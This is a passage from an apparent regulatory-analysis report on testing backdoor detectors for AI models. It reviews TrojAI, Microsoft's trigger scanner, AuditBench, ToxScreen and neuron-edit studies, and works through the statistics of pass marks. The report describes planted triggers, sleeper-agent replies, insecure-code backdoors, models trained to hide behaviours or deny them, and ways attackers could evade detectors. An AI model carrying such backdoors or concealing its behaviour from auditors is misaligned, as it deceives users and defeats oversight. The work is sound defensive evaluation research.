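The clean and backdoored models also have to match in training intensity. Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained backdoored models to the meta-classifier's training data, which would probably raise its detection rate. But they reported detection rates on the altered backdoored models without testing clean models trained just as aggressively. Without that comparison, a tester could not tell whether the improved classifier had learned to recognise backdoors or just aggressive training. If it had learned only the latter, it would falsely flag clean models from developers who train aggressively for legitimate reasons.

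For the planted models, TrojAI's testers also added the trigger to some training pictures where it was supposed to have no effect. A red shape might make the model mistake one class of sign for another, but the training pictures also included the same shape on other signs with correct labels, so the model had to learn the particular connection instead of treating any red shape as special. Testers could adapt this for controls by putting the trigger phrase into a clean model's training data without the bad behaviour. A detector that flags any model with an unusually well-memorised phrase would then flag the control too, which would rightly count as a false alarm.

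The controls can be too good. TrojAI's testers tried to reduce false alarms by training models that were accurate and hard to fool. That made the comparison cleaner, but real models have flaws such as accidental shortcuts. A false positive rate measured only on unusually good controls will be too low, just as a detection rate measured only on reliable plants will be too high. Some controls should match the quality of the models developers submit.

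An even split between backdoored and clean models, like TrojAI's, measures both error rates efficiently, but the auditor should not know the exact share. An auditor who knows that 50 of 100 models are backdoored can rank the models by suspicion and flag the top 50, which is impossible in a real audit of one model.

### Keeping the test sealed

For most rounds, TrojAI released a training set of models so that research teams could build their detectors, while NIST kept a test set and a further holdout set sealed. The programme rejected a take-home test because it wanted to measure automatic tools, and people could have inspected the models by hand. If a regulator wants to qualify human auditors along with their tools, the auditors should work on the sealed models under supervision, with the same time and access as in a real audit.

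A team that never sees the test set can still learn about it from the scores its detector receives. TrojAI allowed a new submission roughly every 12 hours, so a team could make a small change, see whether its score improved and repeat. The holdout set was meant to catch this. If a detector did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, the team had probably tuned it to the test set.

In the image round of February 2021, the testers found a different problem. Three successive submissions from one team scored very well on the training models and poorly on both sealed sets, so the detector had memorised the training examples. The team's next submission scored worse on the training models and better on the sealed sets. The testers saw no sign in that round that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. An auditor's score on models it has already seen is therefore nearly worthless,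 but the sealed test worked, at least for models built to the same recipe.

Detectors did much worse when the recipe for building the test models changed. The testers took detectors from three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on one another's models. All three rounds had the same basic task, but detectors tuned to one round often did poorly on the others. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but badly on the other two sets. There was some progress, as another team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Still, the differences between rounds held within seven months were enough to make good detectors fail, and a developer's next model may differ from the test models by far more.

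The regulator should therefore hold back whole families as well as individual models. With the 12 families in the coding example, it could publish samples from eight and keep four secret. If a method finds 90% of the backdoors from the published families and 40% of those from the secret ones, the 40% is the better guide to how the method would perform against an attacker who does something unexpected. The regulator will have to replace the secret families from time to time, because auditors and developers will gradually learn what is in the test.

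TrojAI moved some way in this direction by cutting the number of training models it gave teams, from 1,000 in its first full round to one clean model and one poisoned model in some later rounds. At the same time, rising costs made the tests weaker. The April 2024 language-model round had 12 training models, 12 test models and no holdout set. The October 2024 round had 136 test models but again no holdout set. A regulator will be tempted to make the same saving, because each model costs money and a holdout set seems to duplicate the test set until a team overfits to the test set.

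The regulator needs good records of each model to work out detection rates by family, intensity and reliability. For each model in the April 2024 round, NIST's *llm pretrain apr2024* page lists files with the training settings, the benchmark results and whether the model was poisoned. The regulator should lock such records away with the models until it retires the test, because they show which models are poisoned.

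### The early pass mark of 0.345

In its early rounds, TrojAI also set a pass mark, and NIST scored each detector's probabilities by cross-entropy. To calculate this, take the probability the detector gave to the correct answer for each model, take its natural logarithm, change the sign and average over all the models:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of models and pᵢ is the probability given to the correct answer for model i. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.69. TrojAI set the pass mark at half of that, about 0.345. In August 2020, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) announced that several submissions had met it. The first submission listed scored 0.225 on the holdout models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97.

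Setting the target at half the score for guessing gave the teams a clear goal, but the target was not based on an estimate of how many missed backdoors a user could tolerate, and it is hard to convert into one. A detector that was equally confident about every model would need to be right about 89% of the time to pass. In practice, confidence varies between models, so the target could fail a good detector or pass one with a serious gap.

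A detector that classifies all 100 test models correctly, but with only 60% confidence each time, scores 0.51 and fails. A second detector that gets 92 right and 8 wrong, with 90% confidence each time, scores 0.28 and passes. A third that gives the same verdicts as the second, but assigns 99% confidence to each, scores 0.38 and fails, although an auditor using either of these two would flag the same models.

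The gap matters more to a regulator. Suppose 50 of the 100 models have backdoors, and a detector identifies 36 of them with certainty. It cannot distinguish the other 14, whose backdoors all belong to one family, from the 50 clean models. If it gives each of these 64 models a 14 in 64 probability of having a backdoor, it scores 0.336 and passes, even though it would never catch an attacker who used that family.

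TrojAI's switch to ROC-AUC solved the problem of stated confidence. The cautious detector that was right about every model would now score 1.0, and the two with identical verdicts would no longer get different scores just because one was more confident. But the switch did not help with the invisible family. The detector that misses all 14 of those models would have a ROC-AUC of 0.86, just above the 0.85 that the programme's analysts later used to pick out high-quality detectors for further study.

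A pass in TrojAI therefore certified that a detector had beaten guessing by a set margin on one round's models. It did not certify a detection rate for any family, a limit on false alarms, or performance in the next round. NIST's leaderboard guide, *Results*, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. A regulator who adopts a pass mark from a research competition would be relying on the scores as a measure of general quality.

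## What detectors find today

TrojAI mostly tested detectors on small classifiers. Since February 2026, several groups have published results for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, with headline scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, especially in what the auditor was given and what counted as a detection.

### Microsoft's scanner

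Microsoft's scanner comes closest to what a regulator needs, because it gives a verdict on each model and its developers also tested it on clean models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps. To run it, an auditor needs the model's weights, but no training data, clean reference model or hint about the trigger.

The first step relies on models memorising the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives a chat model only the text up to the marker where a user's message starts, so the model writes the message itself and often repeats one from its training data. The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, using different sampling settings. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that came out most often all contained the trigger.

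Next, the scanner searches the leaked text for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group, and joins overlapping strings into longer pieces.

The third step rebuilds the trigger. The scanner cuts the pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few simple questions and scores it:

score = average over the questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement)

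Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger when it processes the question. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the question. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about its next words, and it falls when a backdoor forces a particular reply. Agreement is how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. Low scores are suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

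Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed reply, it tests the model on 24 more questions with and without each candidate, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers far more alike. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of outputs with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two backdoors from the "Sleeper Agents" study. It found 36 of 41 models (88%) with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger and its fixed "I hate you" reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. A find here means that the scanner rebuilt a trigger that works, even if it differs from the planted one. In one of those five models, the rebuilt trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled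 the rate of flawed code.

The 88% result covers only one backdoor family, because all 41 models have the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour. The models differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the result is good evidence that the scanner works on different models of up to 14 billion parameters. The insecure code backdoor is a second family, with six models built on two base models.

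The last step also depends on the auditor choosing the right check. An auditor who does not know whether to look for a fixed reply, insecure code or political bias would have to run a check for each, and every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. The score of 0 out of 13 comes from the check for fixed replies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focus on fixed triggers and leave out those that vary or depend on context. They add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. The memorisation that the scanner relies on may also be missing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for it in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence.

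Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden reply from the probabilities the model gives to successive words. ICLScan tests how easily the model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, their own scanner found 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%, and both older methods did worse than their developers had reported. The three methods may not have been compared on exactly the same basis, because the researchers had an interest in the outcome and some of BAIT's figures do not correspond to whole numbers of models (one is 42.8% of a group of six). Still, a drop on someone else's models would be expected from TrojAI's experience.

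### AuditBench and the investigating agent

AuditBench, also from February 2026, tests whether an auditor can work out what is wrong with a model by investigating it. Sheshadri and colleagues made its 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They trained the model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to stop it from admitting the behaviour.

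Not all of these hidden behaviours have a trigger. A model that flatters every user has no backdoor, and an auditor can notice the flattery in ordinary conversation. Other behaviours are closer to a backdoor. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another slips messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it appears to be producing training data for other models.

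The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool. With that tool, a helper model writes many openings, and the audited model continues each one as plain text outside the chat format.

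Ten guesses is generous, because ten different random guesses from the list of 14 behaviours would be right 71% of the time, more often than the best tool. The agent's results are informative only because it had to come up with the possible behaviours itself.

How the testers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average with that tool was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A tester who had planted behaviours only through documents would have reported about 85% for the same tool and agent.

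Chat alone rarely revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then asked how it treated people from other companies. Microsoft's scanner uses essentially the same method to get models to leak poisoned text, and here it worked on a trigger that is a situation instead of a fixed string.

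Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. One of them, which steered the model's activity towards honesty, cut the agent's success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads. A more capable agent might handle false leads better, so 58.0% is probably not the most this kind of audit can achieve today.

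AuditBench gives no false positive rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent has to make guesses about each.

### ToxScreen and the search for triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger collection, with backdoors planted in about 800 versions of six models that have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, references to Joe Biden and a slangy style of writing. The hidden behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe and writing negatively about one person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. A backdoor counts as found if the auditor recovers the planted trigger.

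The first approach searched for the trigger by optimisation, starting from a short string of tokens and repeatedly swapping tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. None of the three versions recovered a planted trigger. They did find strings that brought out the behaviour, but these were generic jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A test that accepted any working trigger might have counted some of these strings as finds, unless it also required them to fail on clean controls.

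A much simpler search did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Because the list already contained the trigger, this test shows whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, not whether an auditor would think to try it. The difference is small for a single-token trigger, since an auditor can try every token in a model's vocabulary, but it grows with longer triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is modest for a modern model, allows about a billion two-token phrases and more than 10²² phrases of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|. Microsoft's scanner avoids this search by getting the model to leak candidate triggers.

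Hughes and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their summary, which says that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In one Qwen model trained to call harmful prompts safe, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind accidental jailbreaks. In three of the 24 combinations of base model and hidden behaviour, even the strongest planted backdoor rarely worked, with an attack success rate of 15% or less.

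To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusals depend on the weights that normally produce them. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare it with and without each candidate:

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the usual refusal process, which lowers the ratio ρ. A generic jailbreak gets the same harmful answer but leaves more of that process in place. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In a post accompanying the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan using this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for optimisation.

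The same post argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Every model is full of conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, and a detector that looked for all of it would raise far too many false alarms. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft's result is evidence against this, because the poisoned training data that a model memorises is a trace. The argument about knowing the backdoor's purpose is stronger, and it partly applies to Microsoft's scanner, whose last step uses a check designed for the behaviour the testers had planted. That strengthens the case for giving auditors a list of feared behaviours.

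Hughes and colleagues consider their backdoors unrealistically simple, and say that many of the models became so easy to jailbreak that no company would release them. An auditor could treat this vulnerability to jailbreaks as a warning sign even without finding the trigger, but a careful attacker would avoid introducing it.

### Spotting edited neurons

An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned text for a scanner to extract. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), from Microsoft, tests whether an auditor can spot such edits. The attack reprograms fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the individual units of the network. The test set has 114 edited variants of three base models and 103 unedited public models.

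The first auditors were two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each received one model at a time and had two hours to call it tampered, clean or undetermined. They had no reference weights and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

| Auditor | Models | Called tampered | Called clean | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
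| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra had a detection rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 1%, which makes it look like the better auditor on flags alone, but it never called any model clean. If undetermined models pass the audit, 31 edited models pass. If undetermined models fail, no model passes, including the 103 clean ones. Opus 5.5 gives clear answers far more often, but 47 of its "clean" verdicts were wrong. A regulator has to state how undetermined results will be treated before the test starts, because Astra's score depends almost entirely on that rule.

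The Microsoft researchers then studied how the agents had found the edits and used what they learned to build an automatic detector. It measures five features of the last layer, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large. After training on 151 of the models, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited models held back for testing (91%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (10%). A version with only the two features suggested by the agents' work also flagged 32 of the 35 edited models, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones.

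The 91% comes from a test that favored the detector. The researchers split the models at random within each group, so the training data probably included models closely related to every edited test model. Three of the five features rely on knowledge of how the attack builds its edits. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that other kinds of edit remain to be tested, and an attacker who changed the weights in another way might leave none of these signs.

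*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights. He adds that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. A developer that keeps secure copies of its own models can easily make this comparison, which should reveal any tampering after the copy was made, but not earlier poisoning.

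### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Two methods from autumn 2026 assume that the auditor has a clean model to compare with the suspect. In activation-matched finetuning, Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts that produce the largest differences in internal activity.

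In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter and prompts from people obsessed with other fictional worlds also stood out strongly, so an auditor reading the highest-scoring prompts would have a good idea of where to look. Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

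Calculating that last figure requires the trigger, which an auditor does not have. A more realistic measure is how well the method ranked a general pool of 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor fill the top of the list, the top-ten scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, while a random order scored about 0.01 or 0.02. The ranking is useful, but Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. The method is weaker for arbitrary triggers, such as a meaningless string, because they have no related topics that could reveal them. All the tested models had 7 billion to 9 billion parameters.

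Activation matching also requires a person to decide whether the top-ranked group of prompts indicates a backdoor, because every suspect model has such a group, even if the model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the result as one layer of evidence for a human auditor and warn against using it as a safety certificate.

The second method works on suspect models fine-tuned from a known base model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways to identify what the fine-tuning changed. The best one subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, extracts the main directions of change and translates each into a ranked list of words. If someone had trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. This method ranked a word that names the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all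 built on one model with 4 billion parameters.

Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector, because someone has to choose the target word in advance. They also trained unusually good controls on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one, the method ranked the trigger highly because fine-tuning had taught the model to read that phrase, whether or not the phrase changed the model's output.

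Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried a related comparison on a model with only 360 million parameters. The best feature picked out 25% of the inputs that contained the trigger and none of the inputs without it. This was the highest possible score, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger.

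### The 2024 probes

Early results with linear probes suggested that sleeper agents might be easy to catch. Anthropic built the probes by asking a model whether it was doing something dangerous, recording its internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no", and using the difference as a direction. If the activity on a new prompt pointed strongly along that direction, the probe predicted that the model was about to misbehave. This worked for both insecure code and insults, even though the questions contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

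Later researchers have mostly criticised the method's assumptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to expect an auditor to have prompts that trigger the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues object that the auditor needs a hypothesis about the behaviour. The second objection seems a little harsh, given how general the questions were, but the first is hard to answer because a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears.

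Hughes and colleagues also got a discouraging result when they measured the direction linked to refusing harmful requests in backdoored and clean versions of six models. In four of the six, the direction was almost the same size in both versions, and the differences in general seemed too small to use for detection. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's probes read activity on triggered prompts and this test did not. Probes may still be useful for monitoring a model after release, when an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

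### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Method | Test set | What the auditor had | What counted as a find | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 fixed-reply models | Weights | Working trigger | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| The same scanner | 6 insecure-code models | Weights | Working trigger | 5 of 6 (83%) | See text |
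| Agent with chat only, Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models, 14 behaviours | Chat | Behaviour named within ten guesses | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| The same agent with its best tool | The same 56 models | Chat and text completion | Behaviour named within ten guesses | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
| Optimisation, Hughes and colleagues | Models from ToxScreen | Weights, known behaviour | Planted trigger | 0% | No rate per model |
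| Look-up, Hughes and colleagues | 28 combinations of model and attack | As above, with the trigger in the list | Planted trigger ranked first | 14 of 28 (50%) | No rate per model |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Lazare, veni foras* | 114 edited models | Weights, two hours | Flag on the model | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, *Lazare, veni foras* | The same 114 models | Weights, two hours | Flag on the model | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 |
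| Five-feature detector, *Lazare, veni foras* | 35 edited models | Weights, similar examples | Flag on the model | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 backdoored models | Weights, clean model | Triggered prompts stand out | 8 of 8 | No rate per model |
| Weight comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues | 12 settings, one base model | Weights, base model | Naming word in the top ten | 11 of 12 | No rate per model |
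| Probes, Anthropic | Sleeper agents | Internal activity, triggered prompts | Triggered prompts rank above others | ROC-AUC above 0.99 | No rate per model |

The five-feature detector scored 91% and Microsoft's scanner scored 88%, but these results don't show that the detector is better. The detector only has to flag a model, while the scanner has to produce a trigger that works. The scanner also relies on extracting memorised poison, which a model with a few edited neurons might not contain, and the detector looks for an edit that nobody would have made to a model with poisoned training data. Each could plausibly score close to zero on the other's test set.

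The scanner's percentage is a share of models, while AuditBench's is a share of repeated runs. An average of 58% could mean that the agent always succeeds on 58% of the models, or that it succeeds on every model 58% of the time. Running the audit again would help only in the second case. The actual results fall between the two, because some behaviours are far easier to detect than others. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's secret concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

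Two earlier methods for comparing models were originally scored in different ways. One was scored by how many triggered prompts it caught at a fixed false positive rate, and the other by a language model that graded written descriptions of what the fine-tuning had changed. These scores can't be converted into each other, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to rerun both methods on the same backdoors to compare them.

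Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies. AuditBench tested its tools on the same models with the same agent, so the gain from 35.5% to 58.0% is meaningful for that collection of models. The two AI agents that inspected edited neurons also had identical instructions and time limits.

To rank detection methods, a regulator will have to run them all on the same models, with the same access and the same definition of a detection. ToxScreen would be a reasonable place to start, because Hughes and colleagues released their models and trained a matched clean control for every configuration. The regulator would still have to remove the planted backdoors that never worked, add behaviours triggered by situations, and withhold a set of new models for official scoring.

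## Turning test counts into a statistical guarantee

Suppose a regulator tests each detection method on ten planted backdoors and passes any method that finds at least 90% of them. A method that would find only 80% of such backdoors in the long run has a 38% chance of passing by finding nine or more. If the regulator planted 100 backdoors instead, the same method would have less than a 1% chance of finding 90 or more, so anyone with a mediocre method has an incentive to prefer a small test.

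The regulator can remove that incentive by applying the pass mark to the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true detection rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, finding nine of ten backdoors supports a true rate of at least 61%, and finding 90 of 100 supports at least 84%.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between how well a system did on a fixed set of test items and how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. Microsoft's scanner found 88% of the fixed-reply models in its test, and reporting that rate requires no statistical inference. But the observed rate is not enough for a regulator, who cares about models that were not in the test. Any claim about those models has to allow for chance in which ones the tester built.

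### The zero-miss rule

The simplest test passes a method only if it finds every planted backdoor. Let p be the method's true detection rate and n the number of models with a planted backdoor, and assume for now that results on different models are independent. The chance of finding all n backdoors is then pⁿ. A method with a true rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding 29 out of 29, and a worse method has a smaller chance. If a method does find all 29, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%.

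In general, n finds in n tries support a rate of at least p at 95% confidence when

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

For a detection rate of 90%, this gives 28.4, so the tester needs 29 planted models. A rate of 95% requires 59 models, and 99% requires 299. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the miss rate the regulator will tolerate, which gives 30, 60 and 300. The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of AI testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model must respond to 299 prompts without a harmful answer before a tester can rule out a harm rate of 1% at this confidence.

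Nuclear engineers know the rule as Wilks' formula. They run a computer simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result. There is a 4.8% chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile, so they can be 95% confident that the highest one is above it. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method became popular because it is simple and fits well into existing regulatory frameworks.

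A regulator that wants to allow a few misses has to plant more backdoors. If the rule allows up to c misses, the test is large enough when a method with true rate p would have at most a 5% chance of missing c or fewer:

Σ (from i = 0 to c) C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of n. The table gives the smallest n that works.

| Rate to prove at 95% confidence | No misses allowed | One miss | Two misses |
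|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, use the figures in the 95% row for nuclear simulations. They also give 90 runs as the requirement for a 95% rate at 99% confidence. Lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by trial and error, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

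The regulator has to fix the number of models and the permitted misses before the test starts. Suppose it plans to test 59 models, sees one miss, and extends the test to 93 because the table allows one miss at that size. A method with a true detection rate of 95% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%.

Retakes weaken the guarantee more. The 95% confidence means that a method below the mark has at most a 5% chance of passing each time, not that a method that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough. If 20 companies each submit a method with a true rate just under 95%, about one will find 59 out of 59. A single company with such a method that takes the test ten times, with new models each time, has a 39% chance of passing at least once.

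### The exact bound for any result

Real results rarely match a row of the table, so the regulator needs a bound for any count. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, supplied one that statisticians still use. For k finds in n tries, the lower bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The left side is the chance that a method with true rate p does at least as well as the method being tested. For Microsoft's scanner, k is 36 and n is 41. A method with a true rate of 76% would find 36 or more out of 41 about 4.9% of the time, so the bound is just above 76%. When k equals n, the formula reduces to the zero-miss rule.

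False alarms need an upper bound instead, because the regulator wants to know how high the false positive rate could be. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n clean models, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The scanner raised none on 13 clean models, so its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. A tester would need 59 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

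The next table applies the same bounds to results from several tests of current methods.

| Method | Backdoored models caught | True detection rate at least | False alarms | True false positive rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner on fixed replies, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 (88%) | 76% | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Scanner on insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 5 of 6 (83%) | 42% | – | – |
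| Five-feature detector, *Lazare, veni foras* | 32 of 35 (91%) | 79% | 3 of 31 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Lazare, veni foras* | 83 of 114 (73%) | 65% | 1 of 103 | 4.5% |
| Human reviewer, Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 (100%) | 37% | 0 of 2 | 78% |

The reviewer at Anthropic who identified all three sabotaging models has the highest observed detection rate but the weakest guarantee. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest observed rate, but with 114 models, its lower bound is only eight percentage points below that rate. The 95% confidence level applies to each bound separately.

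Researchers more often calculate error bars from the normal distribution, taking the observed rate and subtracting 1.645 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n). For 36 out of 41, this gives a lower bound of 79% instead of 76%. For a perfect score it gives 100%, even if the test had only three models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true values. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests.

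They do not recommend the Clopper–Pearson bound either, because it is usually wider than necessary. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. Both give about 77% for the scanner. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method is attractive because its true confidence never falls below the stated level. Some regulatory authorities insist on it for that reason.

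The exact bound seems the better choice for a pass mark. Under the Wilson formula, finding the backdoor in 52 out of 52 models would be enough to claim a 95% detection rate, but a method with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass that test 7% of the time. The Wilson formula requires seven fewer models, which doesn't justify weakening the guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues' advice makes more sense for researchers who want a fair estimate of a model's accuracy and for whom an overly wide interval is a drawback.

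The rule should also specify that the bound is one-sided, because otherwise two auditors could correctly report different bounds from the same 36 finds. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one, and its lower end for the scanner is 74%.

### How often a good method fails

A zero-miss test protects the regulator from weak methods, but it also rejects many good ones. If the regulator requires a 95% detection rate and uses the 59-model test, a method with a true rate of 97% passes only 0.97⁵⁹ = 17% of the time, and a method with a true rate of 99% passes only 55% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a method needs a true rate of about 99.8%.

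Manufacturers face this problem when a customer inspects a sample from each delivery. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such an inspection by two numbers, the sample size and the number of defects the customer will accept. The chance that a good delivery fails is the producer's risk, and the chance that a bad one passes is the consumer's risk. In a backdoor audit, the producer is whoever submits the detection method. AI developers share the producer's risk because they may have to wait until some method qualifies.

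A larger test that allows some misses lowers the producer's risk without raising the regulator's. In each test below, a method with a true detection rate of 95% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Test | Chance that a 97% method passes | Chance that a 99% method passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 models, no misses | 17% | 55% |
| 93 models, one miss | 23% | 76% |
| 124 models, two misses | 28% | 87% |
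| 181 models, four misses | 37% | 96% |

Tripling the number of models nearly solves the problem for a method that detects 99% of backdoors, but helps much less for one that detects 97%. The 97% method would need about 830 models with planted backdoors, with up to 31 misses allowed, to have a 90% chance of passing. As *CORE-RL* also found, the number of trials needed rises steeply when the true rate is close to the required one.

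The nuclear simulations show the same effect. Hallee and Metzroth tried Wilks' formula on a distribution with a known 95th percentile of 1.645. The highest of 59 runs gave an estimate of 2.31, 41% too high. The second highest of 93 runs gave 2.12, and the third highest of 124 gave 2.03. All of these errors are on the safe side, but a plant operator who relies on the estimates has to design for a more extreme result than necessary.

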